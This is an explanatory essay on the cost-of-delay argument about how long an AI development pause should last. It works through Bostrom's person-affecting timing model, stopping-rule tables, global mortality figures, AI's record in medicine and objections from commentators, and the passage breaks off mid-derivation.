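# Arguments that the cost of delay limits how long an AI pause should last

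## What the cost-of-delay argument says

People who make the cost-of-delay argument accept that delaying advanced AI makes it safer, but they add that delay also does harm: people die of diseases that better technology might have cured, other dangers remain, and the benefits of AI arrive late or never. If these harms keep accumulating while each further year of waiting adds less safety than the year before, then a pause has a best length, and extending it beyond that does more harm than good.

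An AI pause here means a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying more capable AI. A single company can pause, a government can order a pause, or several governments can agree on one by treaty. A pause would postpone artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of the cost-of-delay argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He defines AGI and superintelligence only loosely because his reasoning doesn't depend on their exact definitions.

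Bostrom also treats the launch of AGI or superintelligence, when it goes into use at scale, as a single event. He admits that real deployment would more likely spread over years, but a single date makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the reasoning to carry over. The general reasoning does seem to carry over, but the size of the loss from delay is less certain. If weaker AI is already producing new medicines, postponing the last, dangerous step loses less than a single-date model suggests.

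The argument represents the danger of a launch as one number, the catastrophe probability. This is either the chance that a launch kills everyone or the expected share of people it kills. If all that matters is how many years of life present people can expect, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. The two are very different for anyone who cares what happens afterwards, because only the first could end humanity. This further concern is called existential risk, a term that Bostrom (2003) applied in *Astronomical Waste* to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

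The weight given to existential risk depends on which of two moral views one holds. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, which in this debate usually means people already alive. Deaths from old age and deaths in an AI catastrophe are then the same kind of loss and can be traded off against each other. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, whoever they turn out to be, so the loss from a catastrophe also includes the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

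### The stopping rule

The rule is to keep waiting as long as another year lowers the probability of catastrophe by enough to outweigh the cost of delay, and then to launch. Applying the rule requires expressing both sides in the same unit. A convenient measure is the break-even risk reduction, which is the number of percentage points by which one more year must lower the probability of catastrophe to justify the delay.

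In a hypothetical case, a launch today would carry a 20% probability of catastrophe. Safety research would lower that probability by 5 percentage points in the first year of a pause, then by 3, 1 and 0.5 points in the next three years. Each year of delay is as bad as 2 points of added risk.

| Year of waiting | Fall in risk (points) | Risk at year's end | Cost of the year (points) | Net effect of the year | Running total |
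|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15% | 2 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 | 12% | 2 | +1 | +4 |
| 3 | 1 | 11% | 2 | −1 | +3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10.5% | 2 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The best pause lasts two years. A four-year pause is too long, but it is still better than launching today because the running total stays above zero. The pause as a whole becomes worse than none only in a fifth year, if the fall shrinks to a quarter of a point. People who argue about pauses often treat "the best pause is short" and "a long pause is worse than nothing" as the same claim, but the first is much easier to establish.

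The two-year result depends on the numbers chosen. If the cost of delay is 0.75 points a year, the best pause lasts three years. At 4 points it lasts one year, and at 6 there should be no pause at all. The result also depends on how much safety each year adds. If the third year added 4 points of safety instead of 1, it would be worth waiting for even at the original cost of delay.

If each year of delay does a fixed amount of harm, there is a limit to how long a pause can be worthwhile, even if research never slows down. In this example, a pause can gain at most 20 points, because a probability cannot fall below zero, and ten years of delay at 2 points a year would cancel that entire gain. Diminishing returns shorten the limit. But this can be a very weak conclusion, because the limit may be extremely long. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, counting all possible future lives, reducing existential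 risk by one percentage point was worth more than ten million years of delay. At that rate, the limit in the example rises from ten years to more than two hundred million.

The year-by-year rule also assumes that the safety gains come early. Suppose the yearly gains were 1, 1, 5 and 3 points, and each year of delay lost 2 points. A decision-maker looking one year ahead would see a gain of 1 point against a loss of 2 and launch at once, although a four-year pause would have gained 10 points and lost 8. The correct procedure is to compare the total gains and losses for each length of pause and pick the best. This matters in practice because Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress to come late, once researchers have an AGI system to study.

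The second assumption is that delay loses something of value. The expected loss from waiting a year is the value of a year of the good outcome, multiplied by the chance that a launch would bring that outcome. If a launch would almost surely kill everyone, that product is close to nothing, and another year of ordinary life is a gain. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies to people who want to hurry for the sake of the dying that delaying superintelligence would mean more deaths, except that superintelligence would kill those same people. A higher probability of catastrophe therefore increases the gain from waiting and reduces the loss, which is one reason two people can accept the same rule and favor pauses that differ in length by decades.

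### How long safety work takes

How much time safety research needs is a separate question from when to launch under the stopping rule, and it concerns only the risk column of the table. Someone who wants the probability of catastrophe below 1% before any launch can see that it is still 10.5% after four years and conclude that the work needs much longer. Under the stopping rule, the launch still comes after two years, with the risk at 12%.

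The rule sets no target for safety. The risk at launch is whatever remains when the benefits of further waiting no longer exceed the cost of delay, and it may be a risk most people would find appalling. Someone who thinks nobody may run a 12% risk of killing everyone, whatever the benefits, therefore rejects the rule itself, and changing the yearly cost of delay would not change their mind.

The two approaches can also have opposite effects on the length of a pause when safety research is slow. Slower progress lengthens the pause under a fixed safety target but can shorten it under the stopping rule, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Bostrom finds this pattern in his own model, where both very fast and very slow progress favour an earlier launch. If there is no progress at all, the only choices left are to launch now or never, and which is better depends on whether launching at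 today's risk is better than keeping the world as it is.

### Russian roulette and risky surgery

Much of the public argument has relied on two analogies. One is Russian roulette. In 2023, the writer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared building superintelligence to playing it, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell took up the comparison in 2024. A player who puts the revolver down survives, so the analogy treats not building superintelligence as the safe choice and leaves little to discuss except why anyone would build it.

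Bostrom compares the decision to build superintelligence to a heart patient's decision about surgery. The patient has advanced coronary disease and can expect to live several more months without an operation. The chance of a fatal heart attack is small on any given day but accumulates over time. Bypass surgery concentrates the risk in a single morning, and if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. A patient who refuses surgery will still die of the disease, though later than if an operation had failed. Bostrom makes a similar point in response to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, remarking that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

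Each person now living is going to die anyway, but humanity has so far continued because new generations replace those who die. The surgery analogy therefore describes the alternative to acting correctly for individuals but not for the species. The roulette analogy fits the species, which could otherwise carry on if no other danger destroys it, but it doesn't fit individuals.

Readers raised further objections to the comparison with a surgery patient. Commenting on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted to the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and has a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform that decision whoever makes it. Another commenter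 pointed out that a failed bypass kills one person, who agreed to it, while a failed attempt at superintelligence would kill everyone and prevent all later generations.

Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy and says the sick could be helped in the meantime by ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI tools built to speed it up, and preserving the brains of the dead until medicine can revive them. Most people would consider brain preservation a long shot, but the other two approaches are not. To the extent that they work, they reduce the loss from each year of a pause, though they would eliminate it only if they delivered everything a superintelligence would have, just as soon.

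A simpler difficulty is that Bostrom's patient has months to live, while the average person in his models has about forty years. Someone with that long left might sensibly put off a dangerous operation for quite some time if surgeons were improving every year. The analogy is a good reason to weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of acting, since the comparison to roulette leaves out the risk of waiting. But it gives no particular support to haste, which has to be justified by the numbers in the models.

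### From 2003 to 2026

The argument is older than the debate about pausing AI, and most of it is in Bostrom's 2003 paper on advanced technology in general. Each year that civilisation delays spreading into space, the energy of stars goes unused, and Bostrom treated the lives it could have supported as the opportunity cost of delay. He argued that for a utilitarian who counts all possible lives, this is a reason for safety and hardly a reason for speed, since a delay loses a tiny part of the future and extinction loses all of it. The paper's last section considers a utilitarian who cares about existing people. Bostrom wrote that such a person should put more emphasis on speed, and would have to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a species-destroying catastrophe. The 2026 models essentially quantify this trade-off.

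Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeated the point in passing. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, Bostrom held that the person-affecting perspective favours speed because present people may die within the century and advanced technology might save them. The same chapter judged faster progress in computer hardware to be probably bad from the impersonal perspective. *Superintelligence 27* adds its own caution that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by some specific means, people who hold the person-affecting view should start to fear extinction again, because they then have far more years to lose.

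*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives an early rule for when to stop waiting and launch AGI. In the model, waiting carries a background risk, which is the yearly chance of catastrophe from sources other than launching AGI. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate at which safety is improving each year equals that chance. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

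Pausing AI development became a public question in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied within days that six months was far too short and that the moratorium should be indefinite and worldwide. Critics of a long pause answered that each additional year would bring less benefit, while the total cost of delay would keep growing.

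In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Yudkowsky writes that he and Soares would nonetheless consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They want the ban to end eventually, but they would decide when based on the state of the safety work, without taking into account what is lost by waiting.

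Bostrom's paper appeared in February 2026, partly as an answer to them. Earlier work had mostly considered the trade-off from an impersonal perspective. Bostrom took a person-affecting one and asked when a launch would be best for people now alive. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the answer was to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he summarized as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, called the paper a shock to those who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. It was less surprising in light of the end of the 2003 paper.

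The paper also states that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. The models treat the launch date as something one can set, whereas in reality nobody controls it, and a badly made pause could itself do harm. Haggstrom regards the restriction to existing people as a deniability clause, which lets Bostrom publish the case for rushing without having to answer for it. In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and that he had isolated one element of a complicated ethical question to see what follows from it. Isolating an element this way is ordinary practice in philosophy, and anyone who reads the whole paper will find the disclaimers. But the paper also says, without the qualifier "on this view", that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and its nautical maxim is likely to be repeated more widely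 than the conditions it depends on. Bostrom left the companion analysis, from the impersonal perspective, for future work "which might never get done".

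## How many lives a year of delay would cost

Arguments about the cost of delay usually begin with how many people die now. Bostrom puts the number at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. That figure is accurate as a count of deaths, but it is close to an upper limit on the deaths a year's delay would cause, because using it that way assumes that earlier AI would have prevented every one.

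### Who dies now, and of what

United Nations projections for 2026 are slightly higher. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French institute for demographic research, gives 8.30 billion people and 7.7 deaths per 1,000. That works out to about 64 million deaths a year, or 175,000 a day. The projections come from the UN's 2024 revision, which is still the latest, and Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024) lists July 2027 for the next update. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), a fact sheet from the World Health Organization, has 61 million deaths for 2023, or 167,000 a day. Bostrom's figure lies between the two, and nothing in the debate about pauses turns on the difference. (His launch model uses a mortality hazard of 2.5% a year, more than three times the real death rate, so that its average person has forty years left.)

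| Leading causes of death, 2023 | Deaths | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 9.5 million | 16% |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | 11% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 million | 6% |
| Lower respiratory infections | 2.7 million | 4% |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million | 3% |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million | 3% |
| Cancers of the lung and airways | 1.8 million | 3% |

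Noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia caused 74% of deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). This helps the case against delay because most of these diseases become more common with age, doctors can often manage but seldom cure them, and a treatment for ageing itself would presumably prevent many of them at once.

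In low-income countries, by contrast, seven of the ten leading causes of death are still communicable diseases, including malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. Effective drugs for all three have existed for decades, so the people who die of them mostly lack money, clinics or a timely diagnosis. A new discovery would do little for them unless it also reached them.

The figures for individual causes are less certain than the totals. WHO has cause-of-death reports for only about a third of the 61 million deaths and estimates the rest. Heart disease and stroke lead by too much for errors in those estimates to change their place at the top, but the order further down the table may be wrong.

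People are also dying at older ages. Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) reports that 17% of deaths in 1995 occurred at 80 or over, and that the UN expects the share to pass half by the late 2050s. The UN's figures for births and infant mortality imply that about 3.4 million babies a year die before their first birthday. Counting only people already alive when the pause is decided would leave out most of those babies, because they are born later, but they make up only about 5% of deaths.

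Comparing regions by a simple count of deaths is misleading because their populations differ in age. Europe has 11.4 deaths per 1,000 people a year and Africa has 7.5, even though Europeans live about fifteen years longer on average. Europe's death rate is higher because 21% of Europeans are 65 or older, against 4% of Africans. Delay therefore looks worst for Europe when deaths are counted, but counting lost years of life would give much more weight to the young people who die in Africa.

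In *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) expect the number of deaths per year to keep rising as populations age, until it matches the number of births. The later years of a long pause would therefore probably contain more deaths than the first year, though more of them would come at the end of a long life.

### From deaths to deaths caused by delay

To count how many of these deaths a one-year delay would cause, we can compare a future in which AI launches now with one in which it launches a year later. On a graph of deaths in each coming year, the curves for the two futures coincide at first, separate when the earlier launch begins to save people, and meet again when the later launch has caught up. The area between the curves is the number of extra deaths.

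Suppose 62 million people a year would die without new AI medicine, and a successful launch would eventually prevent 60% of those deaths. Suppose also that new treatments spend five years in trials and then take ten years to reach everyone who needs them, so the share of deaths prevented rises by 6 percentage points a year until it reaches 60%.

| Years after the earlier launch | Prevented per year, earlier launch | Prevented per year, launch a year later | Extra deaths over the period |
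|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.9 million | 0 | 1.9 million |
| 7 to 15 | 5.6 million, rising to 35.3 million | 1.9 million, rising to 31.6 million | 33.5 million |
| 16 | 37.2 million | 35.3 million | 1.9 million |
| 17 onwards | 37.2 million | 37.2 million | 0 |

The extra deaths come to about 37.2 million, which is exactly 60% of one year's deaths. The two lags have dropped out of the total. If trials took fifteen years instead of five, every row would move ten years later and the sum would stay the same:

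*extra deaths = deaths per year × share prevented × years of delay*

A fixed lag for trials and distribution changes who dies because of a pause. It does not make the loss of life small, as people sometimes argue on the grounds that the cures would take years to arrive anyway. In the table, nobody dies because of the pause while it is under way. Someone with three years to live dies with or without it, and the people who lose are those who would have died between six and sixteen years from now. A long lag does reduce the loss for anyone who gives less weight to distant deaths, and it means that more of the people affected are not yet born. It also makes launching at all less attractive, since more people die before the cures reach them.

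The calculation assumes that the launch goes well. If there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, the expected number of lives lost to a year of delay falls by a fifth, to just under 30 million.

Medical progress during the pause reduces the total. By the time AI's cures were due, ordinary research, helped by existing AI, might already prevent a third of the same deaths, or 20 of the 60 percentage points. In that case the delay would postpone only the other 40 points by a year, and the extra deaths would fall to 24.8 million. If ordinary research could deliver all 60 points by then, the delay would cause no extra deaths.

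The lag might also shrink if a government spent a one-year pause building trial networks and clinics. If this cut a year off the later rollout, the cures would reach patients on the same date as without a pause. But the government could also build these without pausing, so the saved year counts in favour of a pause only if they would not otherwise have been built.

### Deaths prevented and deaths postponed

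Counting deaths is a flawed way to measure the harm from delay, because a person saved from a heart attack will later die of something else. Suppose AI-designed drugs prevent a fatal heart attack at 72, and the patient dies of cancer at 82 instead. An earlier launch then means fewer deaths at first and more deaths ten years later. Over a long enough period the difference in deaths disappears, but each person the drugs saved has lived ten more years.

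Years of life are therefore the better unit, and the number lost depends greatly on what AI does about ageing. If each of the 37.2 million people in the example would have gained ten years, the delay means a loss of 372 million years of life, or about 16 days for each person now alive. Bostrom assumes instead that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On that assumption, the same 37.2 million people would lose about 52 billion years, which is 140 times as many and equals more than six years for each person now alive.

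Most of the disagreement about the cost of delay should be about whether AI would end ageing or only produce better heart drugs. Nobody can check this yet, but it matters far more than the figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is easy to check and which hardly anyone disputes.

### What AI has done for medicine so far

By late 2026 AI had clearly sped up parts of medical research, but an effect on how many people die is much harder to show.

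New drugs are the most direct test. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90% of molecules discovered with AI passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly checks safety, well above the industry's historical average. About 40% succeeded in the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works. That was roughly average, though only a few drugs had got that far. AI seemed to be helping chemists make safer molecules, but not yet helping them much to predict which ones would treat disease.

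Rentosertib, one of the drugs in this group, did well in an early test of effectiveness. It was developed by Insilico Medicine to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and AI helped find both the drug and the protein it acts on. Xu and colleagues reported a trial with 71 patients in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while patients on placebo had lost 20. This is encouraging, but a trial of that size and length cannot show whether the drug keeps people alive, and regulators normally want much larger trials before approving a drug.

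AI has advanced further in diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. A tool like this could save many people without a trial of a new drug. It already exists, so a pause on more capable AI would not take it away. If anything, it is part of the ordinary progress that reduces the number of lives lost to a pause.

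The most direct evidence on the pace of research comes from *AI in Science* (September 2026), for which Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. *AI in Science* concludes that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

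With the fixed lag in the table, an idea that arrives a year later leads to a cure a year later, but with a bottleneck of this kind the cure may be delayed by less, or not at all. If laboratories already have three years of promising hypotheses waiting and can test only so many at a time, a one-year interruption in the supply of new ones leaves them just as busy. The interruption begins to delay cures when the backlog runs low, or when the missing ideas would have been so much better than those waiting that they would have been tested first.

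Superintelligence might well produce ideas of that quality. It might also ease the bottleneck by running laboratories or predicting which drugs will fail. A year's delay in AI could therefore still delay medicine, but the bottleneck is a reason to doubt that it would do so by a full year.

### How fast medicine could go

The best-known optimistic forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. This might include preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

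Amodei addressed clinical trials, arguing in part that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients and a long time to detect an effect. A drug with a large and obvious benefit can get through trials quickly, as the COVID-19 vaccines did in under a year. If he is right, each year of delay during the period of compressed progress would leave medicine about ten years of ordinary progress behind where it could have been.

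The history of drug development gives reasons for doubt. Scannell and colleagues showed in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Yet the tools used early in drug development, for making and screening molecules and for sequencing genes, improved enormously during those decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

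Bostrom thinks that near-AGI systems are unlikely to bring death rates down quickly, because new treatments must pass extensive trials and then need more time to reach enough people. Yet in his models mortality falls on the day of a successful launch. A superintelligence would design better drugs than its predecessors, and perhaps better trials, but it would still have to observe a drug's effects on the human body over several years. Because this lag would follow a launch whenever it happened, leaving it out does not greatly change the number of deaths caused by a year's delay. But the lag does mean that fewer people now alive would live to benefit from a launch.

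Amodei's forecast depends on a kind of AI that did not exist when he made it, so the modest record of AI-designed drugs does not refute it, though it does not yet support it either. In the formula, the disagreement is mainly about the share of deaths that AI would prevent. If the share is 60%, a year's delay would mean 37.2 million more deaths, and if it is 10%, 6.2 million more.

### Other ways to save the same people

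Some of the people who would die during a pause could be saved without AGI. Yudkowsky suggested ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI tools and preserving brains. Readers of Bostrom's paper added human intelligence enhancement, which might produce better researchers. Existing medicines could also save more people. Deaths from HIV have fallen by 62% since 2000, mainly because treatment reached more people. Extending treatment further requires money and health workers, and it could continue during a pause on AI development.

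Specialised AI is the route that depends most on how a government writes the rules. A pause on only the most capable general systems would not restrict medical models, and might shift researchers and computing power to them. A ban on large data centres or on research into better algorithms would slow medical AI along with other AI. The number of lives lost to a one-year pause could therefore vary widely depending on what the rules covered.

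Bostrom's paper models eight scenarios for safety progress, with several discount rates and degrees of risk aversion, but never estimates how likely it is that medicine could greatly extend life without superintelligence in the next 20, 30 or 40 years. It treats that possibility as a sensitivity check in two tables. One commenter on the paper found this a glaring omission, since the paper gets its emotional force from the daily death toll.

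Another reader defended the paper, pointing out that Bostrom does model a fall in mortality before launch and finds that it lengthens the best pause. That is true, but the critic wanted to know how probable such a breakthrough is, and the paper shows only what would follow if it came. A planner can learn little from a table for a world where people have almost stopped dying without some idea of how likely that world is.

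Bostrom's reply gave no numbers, as he acknowledged elsewhere in the thread. He said that longevity medicine has made slow technical progress so far, and that it would be hard for even a successful treatment to make a global difference if it were expensive. He allowed that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this work, and he agreed that progress in either longevity medicine or brain preservation would be a good way to make longer timelines better for people now alive.

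Slow progress in the past is a fair reason to assign a low probability to other routes delivering the same cures by the same dates, but it is a weaker reason than it looks. Bostrom's own case depends on AI greatly speeding up medicine, and some of that speedup should come before superintelligence. If other routes had a 25% chance of delivering the cures on time, the expected loss from a one-year delay in the example would fall from 37.2 million lives to roughly 28 million, a modest correction to a very uncertain figure. The chance would surely be higher for a thirty-year pause, since researchers would have three more decades to find the cures. Leaving this chance out therefore makes little difference to the case against a short pause, but it could greatly exaggerate the loss from a long one.

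### Brain preservation

Preserving brains after death would also change the calculation. If a later superintelligence could recover minds from preserved brains, the people who died during a pause would not be lost for good. One commenter thought this possibility made some of Bostrom's results absurd, such as the advice to launch immediately at a 50% risk of catastrophe when safety improves by 1% a year. Another argued that people willing to accept a high probability of catastrophe for a very long life should find preservation attractive at the same odds of failure, because a failed preservation kills nobody.

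Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that existing cryonics methods already preserve enough for later revival, and that they had done so for decades. He thought the obstacle was that almost nobody signs up, partly because suspension would cut people off from the society they know. If 1% of dying people chose preservation and half of them could eventually be revived, the number of lives lost to a delay would fall by only 0.5%.

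His reply works better as a prediction than as an argument about what to do. Few people choose preservation now, when they must arrange it privately and most people around them think it odd, but a world able to agree on a pause of several decades might be able to offer it in every hospital. Even then, many people would refuse, some for religious reasons, and no one has yet revived a preserved human brain. A planner could reasonably count preservation as partial insurance against a long pause, but it would be rash to treat it as a replacement for medicine.

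### Who would get the cures

All of these figures depend on the new treatments eventually reaching everyone. Bostrom assumes the same in his models, and his paper excludes from its scope the possibility that citizens of the leading country would benefit more than others. A commenter asked why anyone should expect equal access and listed obstacles including high prices, exclusion by country and capture of the technology by an elite. In the commenter's extreme case, only 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years, which would raise the average life expectancy of people now alive by about four hours.

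The number of deaths caused by a delay depends greatly on whether the poor would get the treatments late or never. If they get them twenty years after the rich, that is another lag, and the delay causes as many deaths as before, only later. If they never get them, AI prevents a smaller share of deaths, so the delay causes fewer. For example, if the cures in the example only ever reached a third of the people who need them, AI would prevent 20% of deaths instead of 60%, and a year's delay would cause 12.4 million deaths.

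Experience with existing medicines suggests that treatments mostly reach poor countries late, and that some of the deaths they could prevent never stop. Combination therapy for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but in 2023 HIV was still among the ten leading causes of death in low-income countries. Deaths from diarrhoeal disease in those countries fell by only about half between 2000 and 2023, although the basic treatment, a solution of sugar and salts, costs very little. Lower respiratory infections killed more than 350,000 people a year there throughout the same period, with no clear decline. Compared with these cases, the ten-year rollout in the worked example looks optimistic.

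Superintelligence could make treatments easier to distribute as well as to discover. If it made poor countries richer, or made treatments nearly free to produce, the old pattern might not hold. A one-time rejuvenation treatment might also be simpler to deliver than decades of daily pills. These hopes are reasonable, but they concern politics and economics as much as biology, and the case for a quick launch depends on them coming true for most of the 62 million.

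Unequal access also means that not everyone who bears the risk of an early launch would benefit much from it. A failed launch could kill everyone, including people who would never have received the cures. They face the same probability of catastrophe as a billionaire but would gain little or no extra life if the launch succeeded.

### Harming the sick or failing to help them

In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter wrote that pausing AI would "likely cause grave harm to billions of currently living people". Others accepted that a pause might leave people without cures but objected to calling this "harm". Whether a pause harms the sick or only fails to help them affects how much its supporters have to justify, because most people hold policies that harm someone to a higher standard.

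The objector argued that a pause is like a government agency refusing to fund research that would cure cancer. A cancer patient may be angry at the agency, or at a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure, but would not sue either of them. The patient would sue a factory whose pollution caused the cancer, because the factory did the harm. On this view, the agency and the pause do not cause the deaths, because the patients die of disease.

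The first commenter answered that a pause involves force. Someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient. A government that forbids companies to develop AI likewise blocks help that others are willing to give, unlike a scientist who decides to stop working.

The objector agreed about the surgeon, and added that a surgeon who walked out in the middle of an operation would also harm the patient, without using any force. But the objector argued that this patient has a claim on the surgeon, while future patients have no claim on a scientist's undiscovered cures, at least where no public money has paid for the work. On this view, forcing a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist but not the people who might have benefited. The first commenter replied that it didn't matter whether anyone could sue, since the patient would still be dead. The objector then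 conceded that the person who dies is harmed, but still blamed the disease and not the regulator.

The case of AI medicine falls between those of the surgeon and the scientist. A pause uses force, which the retirement example leaves out. But the surgeon has a known patient and an established operation, while the cures that a pause would delay don't exist yet and may never come. The gunman also has no safety reason for stopping the surgeon, whereas a pause is meant to keep the launch from killing the same patients.

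Drug regulation is a closer comparison than either. Regulators forbid companies to sell a new drug until trials are complete, and some people die in the meantime whom the drug would have saved. Most people do not say the regulator killed these patients, because untested drugs can also kill. But they expect the regulator to take those deaths into account, and they complain, often rightly, when a trial goes on longer than it needs to.

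The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it also applies to launching AI. Someone who gives extra weight to harms that people actively cause has to apply it to a company whose system might kill people who never agreed to the risk. Because those deaths would clearly be actively caused, the principle would weigh more heavily against an early launch than against a pause. For someone who counts only outcomes, the distinction changes nothing, and a death for want of a cure counts as one death however the policy that delayed the cure is described.

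## A model of when to launch that counts only people alive today

Bostrom compares deaths during a pause with deaths in a failed launch by counting both as lost years of life. For each possible launch date, he calculates how many more years the average person alive today can expect to live. The best date is the one that gives the most years.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never builds it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine ends ageing and the average rises to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of catastrophe is x, people live another (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average after a launch, which is more than 40 whenever x is below about 97%.

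Both figures are rough. Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. This probably understates the time left, because people who have survived to middle age will on average live past 73. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries. About 0.05 to 0.08% of them die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Someone who never aged, and so faced a constant risk of 0.07% a year, would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

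The threshold is much lower if superintelligence adds only a little life, and higher if it also makes life better. Bostrom gives these figures for the highest risk at which launching still raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

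The second row is for a superintelligence that adds 20 years to the average life but does nothing about ageing. A two-in-three chance of living another 60 years gives an average of 40, the same as without superintelligence, so a risk above one third would shorten lives on average.

The headings of Bostrom's two tables describe these figures, including the 97% threshold, as "acceptable AI-risk", which sounds like advice to gamble. One reader objected that the model would equally justify killing 97% of people to give the other 3% their 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. It shows that, given its assumptions, launching raises average life expectancy up to that level of risk. It ignores how the years are shared out and whether the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first. This explanation fits the arithmetic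 better than his table headings do. He told another reader that he had made the point because some opponents of AI claim or imply that such risks would shorten our lives. The model does answer that claim, at least for anyone who accepts the 1,400 years.

The model is also no reason to hurry, because a launch that would raise life expectancy today might raise it more in five years if it were safer by then.

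### Choosing a date

To compare dates, Bostrom adds safety progress. The timing model has five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m₀ | Mortality hazard before launch | 1/40, or 2.5% a year |
| m₁ | Mortality hazard after a successful launch | 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year |
| p₀ | Catastrophe probability of a launch today | Varies |
| g | Rate of safety progress | Varies |
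| r | The same progress as a continuous rate, −ln(1 − g) | 0.105 if g is 10% |

If g is 10%, a catastrophe probability of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. After t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Someone alive today can then expect to live this many more years if the launch comes at time t:

*E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁*

The first part is the average number of years lived before the launch. In the second part, e^(−m₀t) is the chance of living to see the launch, 1 − p₀e^(−rt) is the chance that it goes well, and 1/m₁ is the 1,400 years of life that follow. A longer wait makes the launch safer but leaves fewer people alive to benefit from it.

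The best date is the one at which a little more waiting stops helping. Suppose the catastrophe probability has fallen to p. Each further year brings two gains: the launch becomes safer by r × p, which is worth r × p × 1,400 years of expected life, and people live one more ordinary year. Against this, each person has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch and so losing the (1 − p) × 1,400 years that it would have given on average. Dividing everything by 1,400, the gains equal the loss when

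*rp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p)*

Solving for p gives the launch threshold, the catastrophe probability at which to stop waiting:

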